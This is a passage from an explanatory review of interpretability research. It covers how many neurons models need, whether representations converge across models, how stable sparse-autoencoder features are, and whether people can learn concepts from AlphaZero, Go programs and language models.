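The figure of 92.2% came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported a similar measurement for 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The post reported how many neurons each model must keep per token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%.

In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the necessary share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number that it needs still rose about twentyfold. The other families without experts showed the same trend less strongly:

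| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

A person who spent one minute on each of 286,000 neurons would need more than six months, without sleep, to cover a single token. If 2–4% of the neurons could not be explained, as in Cammarata's audit of a different model, that would be about 5,700 to 11,400 neurons. AI agents can read descriptions much faster than people, but a person would then have to trust the agents' summary.

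These numbers don't fully support the post's title. They measure how many neurons a model uses, and a large model could use 286,000 neurons that each have a clear job. inneratom-ai plan to test Cammarata's figure of 90% in a separate labelling study.

They also found that Goodfire's figure leaves out some active neurons. Tigges and colleagues silenced neurons only in the experts that the router had chosen, keeping 320 of 4,096, and left untouched another expert that is always on. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. If researchers rank all the active neurons together and keep the strongest, 12% are enough.

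The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly legal texts to one expert, that expert's neurons will seem to specialise in law, even if they would respond to many other things. In two models with experts, the researchers grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore came from the sorting. The researchers have not repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the incoming token.

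### Room for both sides

Neurons could be readable even if superposition is common elsewhere in the same model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects to find it in the residual stream but not in the neurons. All the layers have to share the stream, so saving space matters much more there. If features overlapped in the neurons too, she argues, interference would build up and drown out the signal, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the overlap saved. She also points to a method from Goodfire that breaks a network's weights into the separate parts the network uses. It yields fewer parts than there are neurons, but one would expect more parts than neurons if there were many more features than neurons.

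Her view would explain why both camps have evidence. It would also mean that sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream still have a purpose, even if those trained on neurons do not.

### The critics' objections

The essay attracted a lot of attention before any of the measurements appeared. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, praised it and that a researcher there called it a "major moment in scientific history". Specialists were less enthusiastic. *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports three objections from 19 October.

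Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. The first criticism was fair in October, but it applies less well to the experiments that followed. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the larger picture much. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said that he had not announced a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

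Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right because they measure different things. Cammarata counts the neurons that someone can describe sensibly. Hilton estimates how much of a model's working people understand, which includes how the neurons act together. People could understand every neuron individually and still not understand how they interact.

On 14 November, testingthewaters (2026) replied in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asking which texts Goodfire had used. Developers want to interpret models mainly to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and a description that works on ordinary web pages may fail there. The post proposes tests on invented patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, on nonsense, on odd strings known to disrupt models, and on prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. It also suggests that an explanation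 of what a model will do should be more informative than just reading the prompt. For example, someone who reads a question about the fourth Gospel can predict the answer "John" without examining a neuron.

### Results that would settle the dispute

A well-designed labelling study could show whether people can describe most neurons. Independent judges would take a random sample of neurons, decide in advance how weak an activation to ignore, and test each description on new texts, including near misses such as texts about Utah for a neuron described as responding to Colorado. They would do the same for random directions in the same model and for neurons in an untrained one. Heap and colleagues' experiment with random weights shows why the untrained network is necessary. If descriptions of the trained model's neurons did much better than those of both comparison groups, Cammarata would be right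 about neurons.

To test whether the descriptions together explain the network, researchers would have to use them all at once. Nanda and colleagues did this for modular addition by replacing the network's scores with a formula, which improved its predictions. For a language model, researchers would have to replace the activation of every neuron in every layer with a value calculated from its description. Tigges and colleagues' figure of 73% is for replacing one neuron at a time while the rest of the model works normally. With hundreds of thousands of replacements, small errors might cancel out, or they might accumulate from layer to layer until the output was gibberish.

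If the rebuilt model still worked, including on the strange inputs that testingthewaters lists, it would be hard to argue that neurons are the wrong thing to study. If it failed even though each description had scored well on its own, the descriptions would be missing something the network's performance depends on. They might be missing weak activations, differences in activation strength too fine for a short sentence to convey, or patterns across many neurons that don't appear in any single neuron.

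## How representations compare across different and stronger models

Even a perfect description of every neuron in one model would not show whether the patterns exist outside that model. Breiman's 32 equally accurate networks suggest that they may not. Comparing separately trained models should help, because an opaque structure that they share probably reflects the world, while one that appears in only a single model is probably an accident of training.

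### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In the best-known argument for convergence, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on images and networks trained on text are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The title refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The researchers treat a photograph and its caption as two shadows of the same event. They expect convergence because few representations work well for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

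Their mathematical argument concerns an idealised world. Some training methods make two things similar to the extent that they occur together more often than chance would predict. Leaving out a constant:

similarity of a and b = log [ P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Suppose the sea appears in 10% of scenes, boats in 5%, and both in 4%. The similarity is log(0.04 / 0.005) = log 8, or about 2.1. If every scene had one photograph and one caption, and neither left anything out, the captions would mention the sea and boats in the same proportions, and a model trained on them would learn the same similarity. Colours come close to this ideal. Huh and colleagues roughly recovered how people perceive colours, both from the colours that occur together in photographs and from the words that occur together in text. But real captions leave out a great deal, and some statements, such as "I believe in the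 freedom of speech", are hard to convey in a photograph.

### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers cannot compare two models number by number, because the models may have different numbers of neurons in no particular order. Instead, they check which items each model places close together. In this invented example, a vision model receives four photographs and a language model receives their captions:

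| Item | Nearest for the vision model | Nearest for the language model | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | Basketball | Lemon | 0 |
| Lemon | Orange | Orange | 1 |
| Basketball | Orange | Hockey stick | 0 |
| Hockey stick | Basketball | Basketball | 1 |

The score is 0.5, the average share of each item's k neighbours that both models choose. With n items, unrelated models would score k / (n − 1), which is 1/3 here, so 0.5 is not impressive.

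Huh and colleagues compared language and vision models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, measuring the share of ten nearest neighbours that two models had in common. The score expected by chance is about 0.01. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. The researchers left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that models that could solve more tasks had more similar representations.

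### Retests in 2026

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. Some measures compare all the distances in two representations at once, and these give positive scores even to random numbers if there are many neurons and few items. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers. Two models with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers to compare, so their best match will be higher by luck than that of two models with ten layers each. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, repeated the whole calculation many times, and counted only the similarity above what shuffled captions could produce.

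The correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure based on all distances, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. The researchers concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They joined all the items in each representation by the shortest possible set of links, and better models agreed more on which items were linked. The trend weakened when they also required the links to have similar lengths.

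A more serious problem is the small number of pictures. In the invented example, both models match the hockey stick with the basketball mainly because the only alternatives are fruit. With a million more items, the vision model might choose a golf club and the language model an ice rink. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. The agreement between vision and language held up only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, which makes the test coarser. Both kinds of model match cars with cars, but a vision model may pick a car photographed in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption that names the same make. Longer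 captions narrowed the gap, but only up to 100 to 250 words.

Koepke and colleagues also reported that recent language models no longer agree more with vision models as they get better at reasoning tests. Poor captions may be part of the reason. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues tested 21 language models in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026). The correlation between a model's general knowledge and its agreement with a vision model was 0.46 on Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 on detailed captions that people had written for the purpose. It was still 0.59 after the researchers cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Skill at mathematics did not correlate significantly with agreement. The agreement scores were a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 pictures at a time,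 so their results support convergence on broad categories but do not answer the objection about fine detail.

That limits how much cross-modal agreement can help find new concepts. People already have names for most broad categories, and people wrote the captions, so a language model may agree with a vision model because both reflect human categories. Unnamed patterns are more likely to be in the fine detail that vision models share only with one another. Huh and colleagues cite work on "Rosetta neurons", which are individual neurons in different vision models that respond to the same pattern. A Rosetta neuron that nobody could name would be a better candidate for machine-unique knowledge than a high score for shared neighbours.

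### Different feature lists from one network

To compare particular features, researchers need a reliable list of them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a small language model, Pythia, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They then paired each of the roughly 32,000 features in one autoencoder with its best match in the other. They counted a pair as shared if the two features had nearly the same direction, both where the autoencoder reads the activations and where it rebuilds them.

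Only 42% of the features were shared between the two lists. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per list, 30% were shared. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of a typical autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these "orphans" were interpretable. For example, one was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another autoencoder was unrelated. A feature with a clear description therefore may not appear in another autoencoder.

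The network was the same each time, so these differences come from the autoencoder and do not show that separately trained networks differ. The simple type of autoencoder, which penalizes the sum of feature strengths, gave more stable lists than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of features active.

The lists may also differ because each is too short. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) supposes that a model has a fixed set of features and that an autoencoder finds the most common ones first. The paper tests this on two models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the features in lists of 4,096 had a match in all five longer lists, the longest of which had 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. These results are good evidence that the common features are not arbitrary.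 But if the theory is right, rare features are the least likely to reappear, and a pattern that nobody has noticed is probably rare. Before looking for I87, the unexplained feature of CT scans, in a different network, it would make sense to check that it reappears when the autoencoder is retrained on the same network.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Networks can also behave identically but be organised very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* compares pairs of small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture. Researchers can plot any hidden neuron's activation in the same way, which gives a picture of everything that neuron does.

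One of the networks draws a skull, though nobody set out to make one. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they found interesting and a program made variations of the networks that drew them. The researchers trained another network in the usual way, by lowering a loss step by step, until it produced the same picture.

A network that draws a skull can make use of its symmetry. A neuron that computes exp(−x²), where x is the horizontal distance from the middle, gives 0.78 at both x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, so anything later neurons compute from it alone is the same on the left and right. A network could instead draw each half separately and make them match by trial and error. It would then have no single representation of symmetry, and changing one eye would not change the other. In the paper's terms, this second representation is fractured, and also entangled if its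 pieces interfere with unrelated parts of the picture.

The conventionally trained networks had both faults throughout, while the evolved networks were largely free of them. When the researchers varied individual weights, the evolved networks also produced much more sensible variations of their pictures than the conventionally trained ones did. Someone who studied only the conventionally trained skull network might conclude that the skull had no simple structure.

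The comparison favours the evolved network, because the researchers chose a picture that this network was already known to draw in an orderly way. The other network learned only one picture, and Huh and colleagues would expect training on many tasks to leave less room for fractured solutions. The experiment shows that a network can perform well without an orderly representation, but it does not show that large models are fractured. It also exposes a gap in the evidence for convergence, because shared neighbours show that two models put similar things together, but not that they work out the similarity in the same way. If conventional training tends to produce fractures, comparing conventionally trained models will not show what an orderly representation would look like.

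### Whether stronger models are harder to read

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger described a curve of readability against capability that connects Olah's expectations about weak and superhuman networks. On this curve, very simple models are easy to read. Readability falls as models' concepts become confused, rises near human ability, where the concepts are clear and familiar, and falls again beyond it. Hubinger stressed that the post was his interpretation of Olah's beliefs, and the curve was conjectured rather than measured.

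The later part of the curve matters most to people who hope to learn from machines. If Olah is right, microscope AI would get harder just as models came to contain more that people do not know. It may still be possible, since Explanatory Optimism, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it, allows for concepts that take people a long time to learn.

Cammarata's retrained image classifiers fit the rising part of the curve, because the larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, May 2026) was a broader comparison of vision models, and its result was less encouraging. The researchers first examined the usual test, in which people see some images that activate a feature strongly and some that activate it weakly, then pick which of two new images activates it. When the researchers replaced the strongly activating images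 with uninformative ones, people still chose correctly 60% of the time for one model and 54% for another, presumably by ruling out the wrong answer. Differences of this size could reverse a ranking of models.

They therefore designed two new tasks. Participants saw an artificial image made to activate a feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heat maps of where it was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, or described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders and were among the most important for each model's classification of the same 559 photographs. The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people.

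Two of the six models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, trained for general use on pictures without labels (DINOv2 and DINOv3) or on pictures with captions (CLIP and SigLIP).

| Model | Pointing (chance = 50) | Fit of description to images (chance = 0.19) | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
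| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, a model of the same size. People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features but agreed with one another least about them. The choice of autoencoder probably did not cause the gap. When the researchers retrained the autoencoders with new random seeds, 50% to 84% of the features reappeared by a fairly loose standard. Counting only those features changed the pointing scores by at most about three points.

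Colin and colleagues conclude that a model's interpretability is independent of its ability, because their interpretability scores did not correlate significantly with performance on any of three visual tasks. Six models are too few to support that conclusion, since a correlation would need a magnitude above about 0.81 to be significant. The correlations were between −0.48 and −0.60 for classifying photographs and between −0.54 and −0.77 for dividing pictures into labelled regions, so in this sample the models that did better at those tasks tended to be harder to interpret. There was almost no correlation for the third task, telling which parts of a picture belong to the same object.

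The researchers suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which would fit the falling part of Olah's curve. But their results also support a simpler explanation. The pointing score had a correlation of 0.91 with how tightly a feature's activity was concentrated in one part of the picture. People may have done badly because the features were spread over an object and its background, which makes them hard to locate but not necessarily alien. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 and is one of the most capable models in the group. Five of the six models were about the same size and differed mainly in how they were trained, so the study can't show how interpretability changes with ability. It is also impossible to tell from a low score alone whether a model's concept is alien or confused.

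### Agreement on the same mistake

If ten teams trained classifiers on the horse photographs with the source tag, all ten classifiers would probably learn the tag. Their agreement would be good evidence that the pattern was in the data, but not that it had anything to do with horses. An invented calculation shows how much depends on the data. Suppose that an unnamed pattern in one model is equally likely to be a real regularity, a shortcut or an accident of training. A real regularity has an 80% chance of appearing in a second model, and an accident has a 10% chance. A shortcut has an 80% chance if both models learned from the same data, but only 10% if the second model's data lack it. If the pattern does appear in the second model, the probabilities become:

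| Explanation | Before | After a match on the same data | After a match on different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real regularity | 33% | 47% | 80% |
| Shortcut | 33% | 47% | 10% |
| Accident of training | 33% | 6% | 10% |

A representation shared by models trained on the same data is very unlikely to be an accident, but it is still exactly as likely to be a shortcut as a discovery. Large models often have overlapping training data because their developers draw on much of the same internet. Koepke and colleagues consider broad agreement unsurprising for that reason. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers also share habits, such as imitating human performance and choosing designs that run well on existing chips, and that specialised models may depend on shortcuts.

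*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem, an old difficulty in philosophy. If a pattern is active both for horses and for the tag, it might stand for horses, for the tag, or for "horse or tag". Even if it is active for exactly the same pictures in two networks, that does not settle which of the three it represents. Researchers have to tell these possibilities apart by other means, for example by pasting the tag onto a picture of a car.

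For I87, a match in a network trained on scans from other hospitals, with different machines and patients, would be much better evidence than a match in one trained on the same scans. A match in a model trained only on blood tests would be stronger evidence still, because scans and blood tests share few artefacts. But failing to find a match in the blood-test model would prove little. Koepke and colleagues' results suggest that models share less fine detail when they are trained on different kinds of data, and even a real sign of disease would have no counterpart in a model of blood tests if it were visible only in scans.

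## Whether people can learn concepts that only the machine has

Even when models agree, people may not be able to understand what the models share. A more direct test is to teach people a pattern from a network and see whether they can then do something they could not do before. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls a system "ultra-strong" only if it passes this test, by explaining what it has learned well enough that people perform better than they would have on their own. A pattern that people can learn and use on new cases is not noise, but it could still be a shortcut, like identifying horse photographs by their source tag. Somebody therefore has to be able to check the answers without relying on the network. Chess comes close to allowing this, because players can analyse a position further and see who ends up better.

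### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; first version released in 2023) tried to teach people concepts from the machine-only part of Kim's drawing.

AlphaZero combines a network, which estimates how good a position is and which moves look promising, with a search program that uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, an earlier study, had found that many human chess concepts can be read from the network's activations, although it never saw a human game. To find unfamiliar concepts, the researchers needed a method that did not start from a name:

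1. They compared two versions of AlphaZero, one 75 rating points stronger than the other, and kept positions in which the two disagreed about the best move. Any concept behind the stronger version's choice had probably developed late in training.
2. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero chose and lines that its search had considered and rated clearly worse.
3. They recorded the network's activations for every position along these lines.
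4. They looked for a direction in the activations that scored the chosen line at least as high as the rejected ones at every step, using as few neurons as possible.

In symbols, z⁺ₜ is the activation vector after t moves of the chosen line, z⁻ₜ is the same for a rejected line, and v is the concept vector:

minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

As in a sparse autoencoder, minimizing ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v, pushes most of the entries to zero. The problem is convex, so a standard program can find the best solution without getting stuck at a worse one.

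This example uses an invented layer with three neurons. It requires the chosen line to score higher by at least 1, because a vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written.

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.1, 0) |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.6, 0.7) | (0.3, 0.5, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.1, −0.1) |

The vectors (2.5, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0) separate the lines at both steps. The program would choose the second because its entries add up to 2 rather than 4.5. The concept then depends only on the first neuron. In AlphaZero, the layer that supplied most of the examples has 16,384 neurons.

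Schut and colleagues first tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. Vectors for the presence of particular pieces met the condition on 99% of new examples, and vectors for strategic themes met it on 92%. Strengthening a theme's vector inside the network also made AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme, which is evidence that the network uses these vectors.

### Teachable and new

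Many of the vectors found without labels were useless. Some applied to only one position, and others stood for ideas that every player knows. The researchers therefore used two filters.

The first stage tested whether another network could learn each concept. As the student, they used an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. They also trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on the concept improved more than those trained on random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

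The second filter compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from each source through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In the main layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from a limited number of the directions in each set:

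novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this difference was positive however many directions they used. That removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of 1,000 original candidates would have passed both filters.

The novelty score only indirectly measures whether an idea is new to people. AlphaZero's network trained only on its own games, so it may represent positions from those games in more detail than positions from human games, even when they involve no ideas that people lack. A grandmaster may also know an idea but seldom get to use it. The players' reactions are therefore important evidence of novelty, and the players described some moves as "something new" and "not natural".

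### Four champions

Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All have held a world title of some kind. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, without any name or explanation for the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published results do not identify the players:

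| Player | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, White's queen and rooks are all well placed to attack Black's weakened king. The grandmaster captured a pawn with the rook (Rxh5) to continue the attack, as most players would. AlphaZero instead played 37.Qc1, retreating the queen to the back row so that it could go to the other side of the board, where White slowly builds up new threats. According to AlphaZero's analysis, this was the only way to keep an advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but they warn that any label oversimplifies it.

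Another concept involved provoking a small weakness and exploiting it much later. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop just to make Black advance a pawn, then retreated the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. Because the pawn had advanced, White could sacrifice the queen several moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards. With a different concept, a player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but rejected the right move in a later puzzle.

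### Whether practice explains the gain

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. On average, they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but with such a mix of gains and losses the true figure must be at least about 0.3. Even with that larger error, the gain would be unlikely to come from chance alone if the concepts were independent tests. They were not fully independent, because each player supplied the results for three or four of them, and nearly half the total gain came from one player.

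A few hours of ordinary practice would hardly improve players who have trained for decades, but they could have learned what kind of answer to expect. After a dozen solutions in which AlphaZero avoided the obvious attack, a player might look for a quiet, surprising move in every puzzle without understanding any particular concept. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that top players already look for such moves routinely.

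A control group could have shown whether the grandmasters improved because of the concepts they were taught. Other grandmasters would have studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles on unrelated concepts, then taken the same final test. If they had improved as much, the gain would not have come from the concepts. The researchers made this kind of comparison for the student networks but not for the grandmasters.

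Matching AlphaZero's move is also an imperfect measure of understanding. Some players mentioned the right move in their comments but chose another, and the test counted that as a mistake. In one equal position, AlphaZero played a pawn move that forced an immediate draw. A grandmaster objected that other moves carried no risk and gave a human opponent a chance to go wrong. AlphaZero trained against itself, so its training did little to teach it the difference between an easy draw and a difficult one. Copying its move there would count as correct on the test, even though learning to play that way would make a student slightly worse in tournaments.

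*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests testing people's grasp of the machine's concept more directly, by showing them new positions and asking them to predict whether the concept is present. Someone who had only learned to look for surprising moves should do badly if half the positions called for surprising moves of another kind.

The results from four exceptional players suggest that people can learn at least some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts, but they can't show what share people could learn. The researchers chose players who were close to the limit of human chess knowledge and gave them concepts that had passed a strict test of teachability. An ordinary club player might learn nothing from the same puzzles, and the concepts that failed the test might have included the most alien ones.

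### Go before and after AlphaGo

Professional Go offers a larger but less controlled test. After AlphaGo's victory in 2016, strong programs became available to everyone, and players began to train with them. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185, while no person has exceeded 3,900. By the usual rating formula, the best human player could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it.

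Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They measured a move's quality by having a strong program estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the program's choice. If the estimates were 49% and 52%, the player had lost three percentage points. They counted a move as novel if nobody had played it in that situation in the earlier games. After superhuman programs arrived, professionals played better moves and more novel ones, and novelty became more strongly associated with quality.

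The timing suggests that watching AlphaGo was not enough to improve people's play. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of play stayed fairly stable until a free program of this type came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by two percentage points in less than two years, with larger gains among younger players. With such a program, players could try their own ideas and see how it responded, which they could not do by replaying AlphaGo's games.

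Another study by Shin's group used Korean military service as a natural experiment. Players in the army had no access to the new program and did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This is better evidence than the trend alone that the programs caused the improvement, though army players may also have had less time or reason to practise.

Players could have done all of this without understanding a concept. A professional could memorise a program's opening, play it in a tournament and be credited with a novel move of high quality. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of such a program much more often since 2017, which would be expected whether players copied the moves or learned the principles behind them. The measure of quality is also partly circular, because copying the program's preferred move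 gets a perfect score even where the program is wrong. The ring attack on KataGo, for example, exposed one situation that a superhuman program badly misjudges.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked for a change in overall style. They measured how strongly the unsettled areas of a board depend on one another. They had KataGo estimate who would end up owning each point, added a stone at random, and recorded which areas' prospects changed together. After many repetitions, they calculated the strength of the link between each pair of areas and summarised all the links in one number, the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths. For example, if every link has strength 1, four areas score 1 when linked in two separate pairs and 3 when each is linked to all the others. A high score means one move can affect many parts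 of the board.

The researchers added up the average scores over the first 200 moves for professional games from 1980 to 2026. The total was higher after 2016 than before and close to that of Leela Zero, a program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. Memorised openings don't easily explain the rise, because players have usually left known sequences long before move 200. Stronger play doesn't explain it either, since among human players in general the score falls as skill rises. Nor did simple habits, such as playing further from the previous move.

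The result fits the idea that professionals have learned to leave more of the board unsettled, as the programs do. But the increase began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues point to earlier Go programs such as Crazy Stone, but those were much weaker than professionals, so it is unclear what the best players would have learned from them. Modern professionals also capture more stones than earlier ones did and more often play next to an opponent's stone, so some of the increase could reflect a preference for fighting rather than better coordination across the whole board.

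### Naming what a model saw in defendants' faces

The chess and Go players could improve without putting anything into words, but in Ludwig and Mullainathan's study of judges, people's task was to name the pattern. The first difference they named between the paired artificial faces was that one looked "well-groomed".

A name that fits artificial faces may describe only a quirk of the program that drew them. The researchers therefore asked other people to rate photographs of real defendants for grooming. The ratings were related to both the model's predictions and the judges' decisions. Neither demographic traits such as race nor facial traits known from earlier psychology explained the relationship. The researchers then generated new pairs of faces that differed in the predicted decision but not in grooming. People described the remaining difference as a heavier or fuller face, and that description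 passed the same kind of check.

This is closer to an explicit transfer of knowledge than the chess study, because anyone can now rate a photograph and test the claim without the network. The study doesn't establish that judges respond to grooming itself, which may be associated with wealth or with something else they notice in court. The pattern is a discovery when people use the model to study judges, but it would be a hidden fault if a court used the same model to decide whom to jail.

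The transfer was easy because English already had words for the facial patterns involved. If a network had used a pattern that people could see but not describe, the participants could not have written it down.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose coining words to deal with that problem. They accept that a long description in existing language might capture any concept, but compare relying on one to having no word for a house and describing it every time. A word can also combine with others, as "house" does in "houseboat". And a new label, such as "sentiment-M", keeps people from assuming the machine's concept is the same as theirs.

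A language model turns every word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The researchers add a new word, put it in requests such as "give me a [new word] answer", and train only that word's embedding, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves as before unless someone uses the word.

Two demonstrations used new words to teach human concepts to one of Google's Gemma models. The first word stood for keeping to a requested length. In tests that required 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, the model never met the requirement without the new word and met it much more often with it. The second word stood for variety. When the researchers repeatedly asked the model to guess a number from 1 to 9, it mostly guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number within 100 guesses, compared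 with 69% within ten for random guessing. The new word made the guesses much more varied.

Neither word taught people anything about a machine concept. In a third demonstration, the researchers tried to teach one with a word for what Gemma itself rates as a good answer. They had the model score several of its own answers to each question and trained the word on the best and worst. Answers to requests for something extremely "good" in this sense were effusive and scored 3.8 out of 5 on average. Answers to requests for the opposite averaged 3.2, and in the example given, the model refused to supply a recipe. Readers can learn from this that Gemma tends to rate refusals low, but that can be said in ordinary English.

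In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked the model what its new words meant. They tested an answer by putting it into a request in place of the new word and checking whether the model behaved the same way. Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request shortened the replies of Gemini, a larger Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a "machine-only synonym" because no English speaker would connect it with brevity.

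Across seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers, the new words produced on average 92% of the intended change in behaviour. Longer descriptions, which another model summarised from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, produced 83%. The descriptions worked nearly as well, which weakens the case for coining words for such concepts. People had chosen all seven concepts, so it is less clear what would happen with one that people lack.

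One of the later words came closer, because it stood for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to an ordinary answer from Gemma, a property that nobody can judge by reading. With the new word, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers gave it a few examples instead. They did not test whether a person could learn the word. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) later continued in the same direction, treating new words as a way to control models. An equivalent of the grandmaster study would teach people a word for a machine concept, then ask them to apply it to new examples.

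### Beyond games

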